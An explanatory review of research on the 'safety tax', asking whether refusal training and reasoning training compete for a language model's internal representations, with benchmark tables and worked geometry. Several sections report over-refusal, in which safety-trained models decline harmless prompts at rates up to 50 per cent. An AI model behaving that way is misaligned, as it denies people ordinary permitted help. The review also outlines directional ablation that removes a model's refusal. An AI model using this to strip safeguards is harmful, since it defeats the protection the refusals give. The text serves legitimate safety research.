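# Do Refusal Training and General Reasoning Compete for the Same Internal Representations?

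## Refusal training, reasoning training and what it would mean for them to compete

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Reasoning training teaches a model to write a long chain of thought, the intermediate text it produces while working towards an answer, and raises its scores on mathematics, science and code. Developers want both skills in one model, but each kind of training tends to undo some of the other. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to refuse harmful requests, and its average score on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 63.4 to 32.5 per cent in the worse of two cases. Conversely, models trained on harmless mathematics sometimes comply with more harmful requests afterwards. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this effect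 reasoning-induced misalignment in *When Thinking Backfires*.

What developers can do about this loss depends on its cause. If refusing and reasoning need the same representations inside the network, making a model safer has to reduce its ability, and developers can only decide how to trade safety against ability. If the representations are separate, or shared without harm, the loss comes from how developers do the training, and better training can remove it.

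The worry is older than reasoning models. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It meant any additional cost of making an AI system aligned, a definition the EA Forum still gives. Christiano distinguished finding ways to pay the tax from finding ways to reduce it. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured the tax in test scores. They gave language models of different sizes a 4,600-word prompt of example conversations; the small models got worse at language and coding tasks, while the large ones did about as well as before. A few months later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the term for the losses they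 saw in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences. It did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension, commonsense inference and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax. Huang and colleagues narrowed the phrase to "safety tax" and applied it to reasoning models.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which proposes a method of safety training for such models, puts the definition in symbols. Let $\theta_0$ stand for the weights before safety training, $\theta$ for the weights after it, and $J_r$ for the score on reasoning problems. The change is

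$$\Delta_r = J_r(\theta) - J_r(\theta_0),$$

and when $\Delta_r$ is negative, the safety tax is the size of the drop. This is bookkeeping, and it leaves the mechanism open. A model that starts to refuse harmless chemistry questions (over-refusal) can show the same tax as a model that has forgotten its chemistry.

### How the two kinds of training work

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights on a smaller, more selective dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, trainers supply example answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. For refusal training, the examples pair harmful requests with refusals.

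Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between answers. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank answers to the same request and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generated answers, the reward model scored them, and each update made high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, has no separate reward model and trains directly on the preferred and rejected answers.

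For mathematics problems, a short program that checks the final answer can replace the reward model. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, made this the prevailing approach, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Supervised fine-tuning on another model's chains of thought also works. The survey also notes that reasoning models have no obvious structural differences from earlier chat models; developers build them by training a finished chat model further. Refusal training and reasoning training therefore adjust the same set of weights rather than adding separate modules.

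Huang and colleagues studied a two-stage pipeline, a simplified form of DeepSeek's, with reasoning training first and safety training second. The order matters because nothing in the second stage rewards the model for keeping what it gained in the first. This can lead to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old task while training on a new one because the new training changes weights the old task relied on. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats safety training as a hard case of this problem, since the data and the training objective can both change between stages. It also lists other possible causes of the tax, including poor data, badly calibrated refusals and optimiser settings.

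Learning one skill can make a model forget another even if the two are unrelated. Long enough training on recipes, for example, might make a model worse at algebra. The claim that refusal and reasoning compete is stronger. Yan and colleagues explicitly hypothesise that the two draw on overlapping neural resources, and that this goes beyond ordinary forgetting. Testing this claim requires a control, in which the model gets a similar amount of training unrelated to one of the skills. Yan and colleagues used a copying task as their control. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems raised the rate of harmful answers by 5.27 percentage points, while fine-tuning on copying the same problem texts changed it by only −0.05. This is evidence against the wording of the problems as the cause, but it does not show where in the network the effect arises.

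### Neurons, heads and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers with the same design. For every token the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, with $\mathbf{x}^{(l)}$ for a token's vector at the start of layer $l$,

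$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}, \qquad \mathbf{x}^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}.$$

The attention part consists of heads, which carry information over from earlier tokens. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the current vector and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked with two Qwen2.5 models in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, one with 36 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, the other with 28 layers and vectors of 3,584.

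Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and superposition is the best-known explanation. *Superposition* means that a network represents more features (properties of the input such as "is in French") than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in small artificial networks, where the features interfered with each other to some extent. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a minimal case in which two features share one line, the first as $+1$ and the second as $-1$. A decoder that treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second makes no mistake unless both are present, when they cancel and it detects neither. If each feature appears independently in one input out of a hundred, both are present in one input out of ten thousand.

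Interference between two features does harm when both are active, and mathematics problems rarely contain harmful requests. Refusal and reasoning could therefore overlap quite a lot in storage without doing much damage to scores on a mathematics benchmark.

Shi and colleagues also warn against inferring superposition from how individual neurons respond. If two features lie along the two axes of a plane, one per neuron, and the whole arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features. The features are still at right angles, though, and rotating back recovers them perfectly. Features can therefore have separate directions even when each neuron responds to several of them, where a *direction* is a unit vector in activation space along which some property varies. Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this weakens neuron-level evidence in practice. Arora, Wu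 and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found MLP neurons to be as sparse a set of features as those extracted with sparse autoencoders, a standard tool for finding directions, so neurons may be a more useful unit of analysis than the rotation example suggests.

### Finding a direction and measuring an angle

Researchers usually find a direction by difference-in-means. They run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest, average the activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, while Zhu and colleagues paired each harmful request with a refusal and with a compliant answer. The difference between the averages, scaled to unit length, is a refusal direction.

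In a two-dimensional example, suppose two harmful prompts give the activations $(5,3)$ and $(3,5)$, with mean $(4,4)$, and two harmless ones give $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, with mean $(1,0)$. The difference between the means is $(3,4)$, which has length 5, so the refusal direction is $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. Suppose also that the activations average $(6,1)$ for correct solutions to mathematics problems and $(1,6)$ for incorrect ones. The difference is $(5,-5)$, so the reasoning direction is $\hat{\mathbf{q}} \approx (0.71,\ -0.71)$.

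The *cosine similarity* of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Here it is $(3 \times 5 - 4 \times 5)/(5 \times 7.07) \approx -0.14$, so an activation that moves ten units along the reasoning direction moves 1.4 units backwards along the refusal direction.

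*Projection* gives the part of an activation that lies along a direction. For $\mathbf{x} = (2,1)$ the component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$. Directional ablation subtracts that part, which leaves

$$\mathbf{x}' = (2,1) - 2\,(0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.8,\ -0.6),$$

a vector with no refusal component at all. The subtraction has also moved $\mathbf{x}$ along the reasoning direction, from 0.71 to 0.99. Had the two directions been orthogonal, the reasoning component would have stayed the same.

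Difference-in-means captures whatever differs on average between the two sets of prompts. If the harmful prompts are shorter, some of the vector encodes length. One vector may also not capture all refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports kinds of refusal that remain after a single safety direction is removed.

A cosine also needs a baseline, and intuition from two or three dimensions supplies the wrong one. Draw two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions. Nothing changes if one rotates the space until the first vector lies along the first axis, and the cosine is then simply the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/d$ and a typical coordinate has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For large $d$ the coordinate follows a bell curve closely, and the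 mean absolute value of a bell curve around zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\cos| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}.$$

For $d = 2{,}048$ this gives 0.018, an angle of about 89 degrees, and for $d = 3{,}584$ it gives 0.013. In a plane the exact average is 0.64. Finding that a model's refusal and reasoning directions are nearly orthogonal therefore does not show that training separated them, because two arbitrary directions would be nearly orthogonal too.

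By the same measure, a small cosine can be a real effect. At $d = 2{,}048$, about 95 per cent of random pairs of directions have a cosine within 0.043 of zero, so −0.14 is far outside that range. The effect may still matter little, because the two directions share only 2 per cent of their squared length. Activations in real models also do not spread evenly in all directions, and a few dominant directions can raise the cosine between unrelated properties. Zhu and colleagues correct for this by whitening, which rescales the activations to even out the spread. Another sensible check is to compare against directions for unrelated properties in the same model.

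### Four meanings of "compete"

Researchers who say that refusal and reasoning compete, or are entangled, may mean any of four things. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others without further argument.

The simplest version of the claim is that the network uses the same neurons or attention heads for both skills. Ablation tests this by switching off chosen components and running the model again. If the claim is right, switching off the neurons that refusal depends on should lower mathematics scores more than switching off the same number of random neurons from the same layers. The claim fails if refusal collapses and mathematics scores don't change, and it fails more decisively if ablating the components that mathematics depends on also leaves refusal intact. A positive result is harder to interpret because, as in the rotation example, the two skills may share neurons but use different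 directions.

Competition between directions means that the refusal and reasoning directions are not orthogonal, so moving activations along one also moves them along the other. Zhu and colleagues turned to directions hoping to separate behaviours that share neurons. If the directions compete, their cosine similarity should be reliably beyond the chance level, and intervening on one direction should change the other behaviour. The intervention is the more important test, because the network may not use a direction that an observer can read. If subtracting the refusal direction abolishes refusal but leaves reasoning scores unchanged, as Arditi and colleagues report for general capabilities, that would be evidence against this kind of competition, at least for that direction.

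Gradient conflict concerns the training step. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises with each weight, and training moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ against it. Write $g_{\text{ref}}$ for the gradient of the refusal loss and $g_{\text{reas}}$ for that of the reasoning loss. After one step of refusal training,

$$L_{\text{reas}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{ref}}) \approx L_{\text{reas}}(\theta) - \eta\, \langle g_{\text{reas}},\, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle.$$

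A negative inner product makes the reasoning loss go up. If this account is right, negative inner products should be common in the runs that lose the most ability, and removing the conflicting part of each step should preserve the scores. It would be evidence against the account if the full loss of ability remained after the removal. A run that lost ability while its inner products stayed near zero would also be evidence against it, but only if the steps were small, because the formula is a first-order approximation. Sun and colleagues claim only that it describes one important source of the lost ability. Gradients also depend on the examples that produce them, so a conflict is as much evidence about the two datasets as about the model.

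Finally, the overall weight changes may overlap. A *task vector* is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it. If refusal and reasoning compete in this sense, their task vectors should concentrate in the same weights, or in the same subspace (the set of all combinations of a few directions), more than those of two unrelated fine-tuning runs do. Keeping refusal training away from the weights that reasoning needs should also preserve reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method based on that assumption, RPSA, which freezes the parameters critical for reasoning during safety training. The prediction would be wrong if freezing those parameters preserved reasoning no better than freezing an equal number of others. Even heavy overlap would be harmless if adding both task vectors to the original model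 preserved both skills.

A result from Yan and colleagues shows why these distinctions matter. Some models in the Qwen3 family let the user switch the chain of thought on or off. The 32-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers 7.6 per cent of the time with it off and 23.1 per cent with it on. Because the weights are identical in both conditions, the difference cannot come from a gradient step or a new weight change. It must arise in the activations as the model writes.

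### Sharing that helps

Overlap between refusal and reasoning is not necessarily harmful. A model that works out in its chain of thought that a request would hurt someone, and then declines, is using reasoning to refuse. Wang and colleagues describe the early hope that the ability to think would carry over to safety in this way, but find that recent work does not support it. Training can still encourage this use of reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* first fine-tunes a model to reason about safety before it answers, then applies reinforcement learning.

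In a cleaner comparison, Yan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the chains of thought in a mathematics dataset in two ways. One version contained lazy habits, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, and the other had such habits removed. After fine-tuning on the lazy version, all eight models tested gave harmful answers more often. After fine-tuning on the cleaned version, five of the eight gave them less often than before any fine-tuning, with a drop of 6.8 percentage points for Phi3.5-Mini. Mixtral-8x7B was among the exceptions, with a rise of 29.2 points. Still, the five decreases are hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning in itself displaces refusal.

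Helpful sharing complicates the ablation test in particular. If a model refuses by reasoning, switching off its reasoning neurons will reduce refusal, just as it would if the sharing were harmful. Neuron overlap can't distinguish the two cases either, because it has no sign. Cosines and gradient inner products are signed, which is a good reason to prefer them where they are available. A positive value means that improving one skill also improves the other somewhat, at least locally.

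### A full network or a damaged one

Even if a refusal run makes a model worse at mathematics, through interference in one of the four senses, that would not show that safety must reduce ability. A capacity limit would mean that no setting of the weights in a network of that size does both things well. Damage means that this run ended at a poor setting although better ones exist. One model of the same size with both skills intact would rule out a capacity limit, but failed recipes cannot establish one, however many there are. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights for five passes over 1,000 safety examples, and they call the resulting trade-off seemingly unavoidable only for the sequential pipeline they studied.

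InstructGPT is an early example of reinforcement learning damaging a model's performance. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text, without making people like the answers any less. The network was the same size as before, so it had always had the capacity for the performance it recovered. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining loss came from a lack of capacity.

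If refusal training and reasoning training competed for limited capacity, larger models should lose less performance. Askell and colleagues found a similar pattern, but they changed only the prompt, not the weights, and they suspect that the long prompt confused the small models. Geometry also gives little reason to expect a shortage of room. A bound reviewed by Shi and colleagues shows that $n$ feature directions in $m$ dimensions must include a pair whose cosine has an absolute value of at least $\sqrt{(n-m)/(m(n-1))}$. With 2,048 dimensions and twice as many features, this minimum is 0.016, slightly less than the average absolute cosine between two random directions. Adding a few directions for refusal would barely raise this minimum. Computation offers a better argument for a limit, since some families of tasks require a wider layer to compute the answers than to store them. Only training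 experiments can settle whether refusing and reasoning together come near such a limit in a model with billions of parameters.

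## How much reasoning ability refusal training costs

The term "safety tax" comes from an experiment by Huang and colleagues on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that another group had made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen-32B-Instruct on about 1,000 worked solutions. Huang's group gave the model five passes of safety training, which took only ten to fifteen minutes on eight H200 GPUs.

The study compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which was built for the study, the chain of thought is always the same six words, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In the other, a sample from SafeChain, the chain of thought discusses the particular request at length before the refusal.

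Three benchmarks measured reasoning: AIME24 (30 problems from an American high-school math competition), GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science) and MATH500 (500 competition problems). The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful test prompts that drew an answer that a classifier labeled harmful.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
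| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B (after reasoning training) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the average reasoning score by more than reasoning training had raised it, leaving it eight points below the original Qwen model's. SafeChain lowered the average by 7.09 points and left the harmful score almost twice as high as Qwen's. Nearly half of SafeChain's drop comes from a difference of three problems on AIME24, so I would not rely on its exact size.

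 The DirectRefusal loss is far too large for that worry: on MATH500 the number of correct answers fell from 458 to 244.

Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA and harm measurements on two more reasoning models built from the same Qwen model. DirectRefusal lowered GPQA from 55.56 to 40.40 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and from 49.49 to 34.85 for LIMO-32B. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only one point, perhaps because another DeepSeek model had written its examples. LIMO-32B lost eight points with SafeChain, and its harmful score went from 29.50 to 30.50. It lost reasoning ability without becoming safer, which does not fit well with the view that models lose reasoning ability in exchange for learning to refuse. The results also conflict with *SafeChain*, the paper that introduced the dataset, which reported that two models fine-tuned on it kept their performance on six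 reasoning benchmarks.

Reasoning training, in turn, made the models more harmful. It raised the harmful score from 16.70 to 60.40 for s1.1-32B, 50.70 for the DeepSeek model and 29.50 for LIMO-32B. The models that gained most on GPQA also became most harmful, but three models from one base are weak evidence of a link. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) followed the open model OLMo 3 through its training. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0 per cent of the prompts in one test, compared with 3.9 per cent for the finished chat version and 7.6 per cent for the finished reasoning version. The two finished versions differ in more than reasoning, but the gap between them is far smaller than the increases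 Huang and colleagues measured.

### Scores below chance

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, ran refusal training on ordinary chat models. Their safety data were about 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), each paired with a safe reply. They fine-tuned all the weights, either on these examples alone or on these mixed with 12,000 general instructions. The table gives scores on MATH-500 and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

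| Model | MMLU before | Safety data only | Mixed data | MATH-500 before | Safety data only | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.48 | 9.34 | 63.41 | 45.8 | 32.6 | 42.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.81 | 6.25 | 55.50 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.43 | 67.22 | 68.84 | 71.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.49 | 45.18 | 74.68 | 74.8 | 59.4 | 65.4 |

Llama's 9.34 looks like a catastrophe, but it is too low to be ignorance. Each MMLU question has four options, so a model that knew nothing and guessed would score about 25. Mou and colleagues counted an answer only if it began with the right letter, which means that a refusal scored zero. Write $c$ for the share of questions that got a usable letter and $a$ for the accuracy on those questions. The score is then

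$$J = c \cdot a.$$

If Llama had kept all its knowledge, $a$ would be about 0.54, and a score of 9.34 per cent would require $c \approx 0.17$. If it had lost it all and was guessing, $a$ would be 0.25 and $c$ would be about 0.37. So between 63 and 83 per cent of the questions got no usable answer.

Mou and colleagues read the outputs of these models and found frequent refusals of harmless instructions. The recovery with mixed data also suggests that the models were refusing questions rather than lacking the knowledge to answer them. Twelve thousand general examples are far too few to reteach 57 subjects, but they could easily teach a model to answer ordinary questions. Llama finished nine points above its starting score, so the original model was probably also losing points because of the answer format. Another Llama run, using direct preference optimisation on safety data alone, scored 11.83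 on MMLU, but its MATH-500 score was 45.8 both before and after training. A model that had lost most of its knowledge would be unlikely to do as well at mathematics as before.

Refusals explain only part of the losses in the table. With mixed data, Qwen2.5-7B recovered to within two points of its original MMLU score but stayed ten points down in mathematics, and the 14-billion-parameter version stayed nine points down. The models could have lost mathematical ability, or the general examples could have taught them to show less working. The training method also matters, since training a small low-rank addition on the same safety data lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score by only one point.

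The learning rate may also affect how much reasoning ability is lost. Mou and colleagues used a rate of $10^{-6}$ for full-parameter fine-tuning and warn that higher rates tend to cause catastrophic forgetting. Huang and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-5}$, which is fifty times as high.

### What a lower score can mean

A benchmark score can fall after refusal training even if the model has lost no reasoning ability, because it refuses harmless questions, produces too little reasoning, or gives its answer in a form that the grader rejects. The drop reflects a loss of reasoning ability only when the model can no longer solve the problems.

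Reasoning scores can also fall without any training. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, added three kinds of safety prompt to the input of two reasoning models. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 88 per cent to between 75 and 81 for one model, and from 92 to between 81 and 87 for the other. Forgetting cannot explain these drops, because the models' weights did not change.

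Short thinking is a plausible cause of the DirectRefusal losses, since that dataset contains 1,000 examples of a six-word chain of thought. *ThinkEdit* (2025) found that reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 are markedly less accurate when they think very briefly, even though one would expect them to think briefly about easy questions. After DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B scored close to the original Qwen model on AIME24, and the DeepSeek model matched Qwen's GPQA score exactly. Both results are consistent with the models having stopped thinking at length. But s1.1-32B also fell 16 points below Qwen on MATH500, so something else must have gone wrong there.

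### Telling the causes apart

The easiest check is to read the outputs. An evaluator can sort them into refusals, unusable answers and real attempts, then compute $c$ and $a$ separately. The original model's accuracy should be measured on the same questions the refusal-trained model attempted, because a model that refuses the hard ones will otherwise look better than it is. The evaluator should also count refusals and unusable answers separately. In a safety test reported by Latif and colleagues, the reasoning model VibeThinker-3B produced a final answer to only 63.8 per cent of the prompts. Counting the missing answers as safe would have cut its unsafe rate from 18.3 to 11.7 per cent, even though failing to finish an answer is not a refusal.

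If accuracy on attempted questions has fallen, the next step is to test whether longer thinking restores it. *SafeChain* describes decoding strategies that make a model think less or more without changing its weights. The paper uses them to improve safety, but they could also be used to make a model trained on DirectRefusal think longer on mathematics problems. If its score recovered, the training would have changed how much the model thinks by default without reducing its reasoning ability.

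Brief retraining can reveal an ability that a change of format does not. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented biographies, taught it to answer questions about those people, and then trained it on questions about new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10. They then retrained the model on half of the old questions, and its accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100 per cent. When they did the same at the end of the new training, it reached 96 per cent. The retraining half did not contain the answers to the test half, so the model must have retained them.

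The same test on s1.1-32B would need a control. About 1,000 examples were enough to turn Qwen-32B-Instruct into a reasoning model, so retraining on that many could teach the skill from scratch. A fairer test would retrain s1.1-32B on a few dozen problems and train the original Qwen model on the same ones. If s1.1-32B recovered and Qwen barely improved, that would mean the ability had survived refusal training.

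The measured loss of reasoning ability may also depend on when the model is tested. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on synthetic facts and then on new facts only. Recall of some old facts collapsed, partly returned without further training on them, and then slowly declined. Early in such a run, a low score mostly reflects facts that the model still stores but can't retrieve. Later, more of it reflects facts the model has lost. These experiments tested factual recall, and reasoning may behave differently, but they are a good reason to test at several points in training.

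### Measurements from 2026

Newer studies mostly find smaller losses. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied DirectRefusal to four smaller reasoning models and averaged each model's scores on four benchmarks. Qwen3-4B's average fell from 74.47 to 74.29, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 76.08 to 77.98. The two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost 1.5 and 4.7 points. Qwen3-8B's rise comes entirely from GPQA, a science benchmark. All eight safety methods in the study raised its GPQA score by at least seven points, so the starting score probably understated the model's science ability. On the other three benchmarks, DirectRefusal changed Qwen3-8B's score by less than a point.

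The same training made all four models refuse far more harmless requests. On XSTest, which includes safe questions that sound dangerous, over-refusal rose from about 1 per cent or less to between 32 and 50 per cent. A model can apparently become much too cautious and still solve mathematics problems, as long as they do not look like harmful requests.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, found a similar split with their own method, which combines safety and reasoning data in reinforcement learning. Average scores on mathematics, code and knowledge went from 45.94 to 47.39 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 65.50 to 64.82 at 7 billion and from 73.35 to 73.84 at 14 billion. But over-refusal rose from 4.67 to 47.67 per cent when the training data had no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and to 22.33 per cent when such prompts were added. For the full DeepSeek-R1, which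 has 671 billion parameters and is the largest model in any of these studies, they report a small fall on MMLU, from 86.63 to 85.29, but MMLU tests knowledge more than long reasoning.

Safety training can still reduce reasoning ability, though. In the same comparison, two earlier safety methods, STAR-1 and Alpha-Align, lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning score by 4.7 and 9.0 points, respectively. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) likewise reports that a method called R2D lowered reasoning scores on every benchmark tested, while the paper's own method largely preserved them.

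Latif and colleagues tried to make VibeThinker-3B safer using only 30 training prompts. Their method adds random noise to copies of the model's weights, moves the model towards the copies that behave best, and pulls it back towards its starting weights. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4 to 9.9 per cent, and the model solved one fewer mathematics problem out of 200. After a more standard reinforcement-learning run, it solved ten fewer, and the unsafe rate was still 15.2 per cent. The two runs used different amounts of data, and neither was properly tested for over-refusal. Still, as with LIMO-32B, the run that reduced reasoning more also improved safety less.

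DirectRefusal lowered one model's score by 31 points and barely changed another's, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the model and the training recipe. Scores cannot show where in the network the loss arises, because shared neurons, conflicting gradients and a learned habit of short replies could all produce the same drop on MATH500. Even a full recovery after retraining would show only that the ability had survived.

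## Whether the training data explain the loss

Refusal training could damage reasoning even if the two skills shared no specific internal representations. People or other models usually write the training examples, so a reasoning model trained on them learns to imitate reasoning unlike its own. If this causes the damage, training on any text in a style unlike the model's own would do similar damage, even without refusals. Researchers call this problem *distribution mismatch*. The model assigns the examples a low probability, which means it would rarely write such text itself.

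Perplexity, a common measure of mismatch, is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of a text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty about each token is equal to that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity for the small reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B. Examples from STAR-1, a dataset of 1,000 safety examples with reasoning written by a larger model, had a perplexity of 7.35, compared with 1.55 for safety examples that Qwen3-1.7B had written itself.

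If the mismatch account is right, keeping the goal of refusal but changing the training text to suit the model should remove most of the safety tax with no loss of safety. If refusal and reasoning instead compete for a fixed stock of representations, reaching the same level of safety should reduce reasoning ability by about the same amount, whichever data are used.

### Rewriting refusals in the model's own words

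In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues took three existing safety datasets and had the reasoning model s1.1-7B restate every chain of thought and answer. They kept the original where a restatement exceeded 5,000 tokens or contained comments on the instructions. They then trained all of the model's weights, once on the original examples and once on the restated ones.

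Training on the original version of DirectRefusal, which has a fixed six-word chain of thought, lowered the model's average on four reasoning benchmarks from 57.8 to 18.5 per cent. The rewritten version lowered it only to 48.7 per cent, so rewriting removed 77 per cent of the drop. Rewriting removed 58 per cent of the drop for R1-ACT, a dataset whose reasoning follows a fixed three-step pattern, but only 20 per cent for STAR-1.

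Some of the reasoning loss that Xie and colleagues attribute to mismatched wording may come from training a model on one repeated pattern. DirectRefusal and R1-ACT each use the same pattern in every example, and rewriting probably breaks it up. STAR-1's reasoning already varies from request to request, and rewriting helped it least.

A further test used 600 DirectRefusal examples and varied how many were rewritten. Reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0 per cent with none rewritten to 66.4 per cent with all rewritten. Models that had lost more accuracy also gave answers to mathematics problems that were less similar to the original model's. That correlation is weak evidence, because a model that refuses to answer a mathematics problem does badly on both measures. The grading also probably missed many correct solutions. The chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 19.2 per cent on MATH500 in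 this study, while Mou and colleagues measured 71.2 per cent for a Qwen2.5-7B model.

Training s1.1-7B on just ten examples from STAR-1 raised its average safety score from 38.3 to 98.2 per cent, almost exactly what 1,000 examples achieved. The model must already have been able to recognise harmful requests, which makes it less likely that refusal training needs much extra capacity in the network. The ten examples also made the model refuse 70 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so they did not teach it to refuse selectively.

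### Refusals the model writes itself

Lee and colleagues trained the model only on its own answers. In their method, ThinkSafe, a frozen copy of the model answers harmful prompts preceded by an instruction such as "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." It answers harmless prompts without the instruction. A separate classifier discards unsafe answers, and the model then trains on the rest with the instruction removed.

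A short calculation shows why a model's own answers should disturb it least. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are identical. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over answers to a prompt, and let the classifier accept a fraction $\alpha$ of them. Write $p^+$ for the accepted part of $p$, scaled up to sum to one, so that $p = \alpha p^+$ on accepted answers. For any distribution $r$ that contains only accepted answers,

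$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = \sum_y r(y)\log\frac{r(y)}{\alpha\, p^+(y)} = -\log\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^+).$$

The term $-\log\alpha$ is the minimum change needed to make the model safe on that prompt. If the model refuses one time in ten, the term is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$; on harmless prompts, where the classifier accepts nearly everything, it is close to zero. The other term is zero only if $r = p^+$, that is, when the model trains on its own accepted answers. Training on another model's text adds to the change without making the answers any more acceptable. ThinkSafe's instruction shifts the wording somewhat, so its refusals only approximate $p^+$. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a small divergence does not guarantee good benchmark scores.

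In tests on seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the average reasoning score was 64.4 per cent before safety training, 62.9 after training on SafeChain and 65.5 after ThinkSafe. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score without improving safety overall, whereas ThinkSafe cut the average rate of safety errors (harmful answers and refusals of harmless prompts) from 37 to 21 per cent.

Swapping data between two models better isolates the effect of which model wrote the training text. Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B each generated safety data with the ThinkSafe procedure, then trained on the other's data. Both lost reasoning ability. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points, compared with half a point when it trained on its own data. Copying the DeepSeek model, which is weaker at reasoning, can't explain the whole drop, because Qwen3-1.7B ended about 11 points below it.

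But familiar wording alone did not prevent the loss. When Lee and colleagues removed the chain of thought from the self-written refusals, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's reasoning score fell from 67.6 to 64.1 per cent and its safety also got worse. They suggest that switching between thinking on harmless prompts and not thinking on harmful ones disrupts the model's usual behaviour, but their experiment does not test this.

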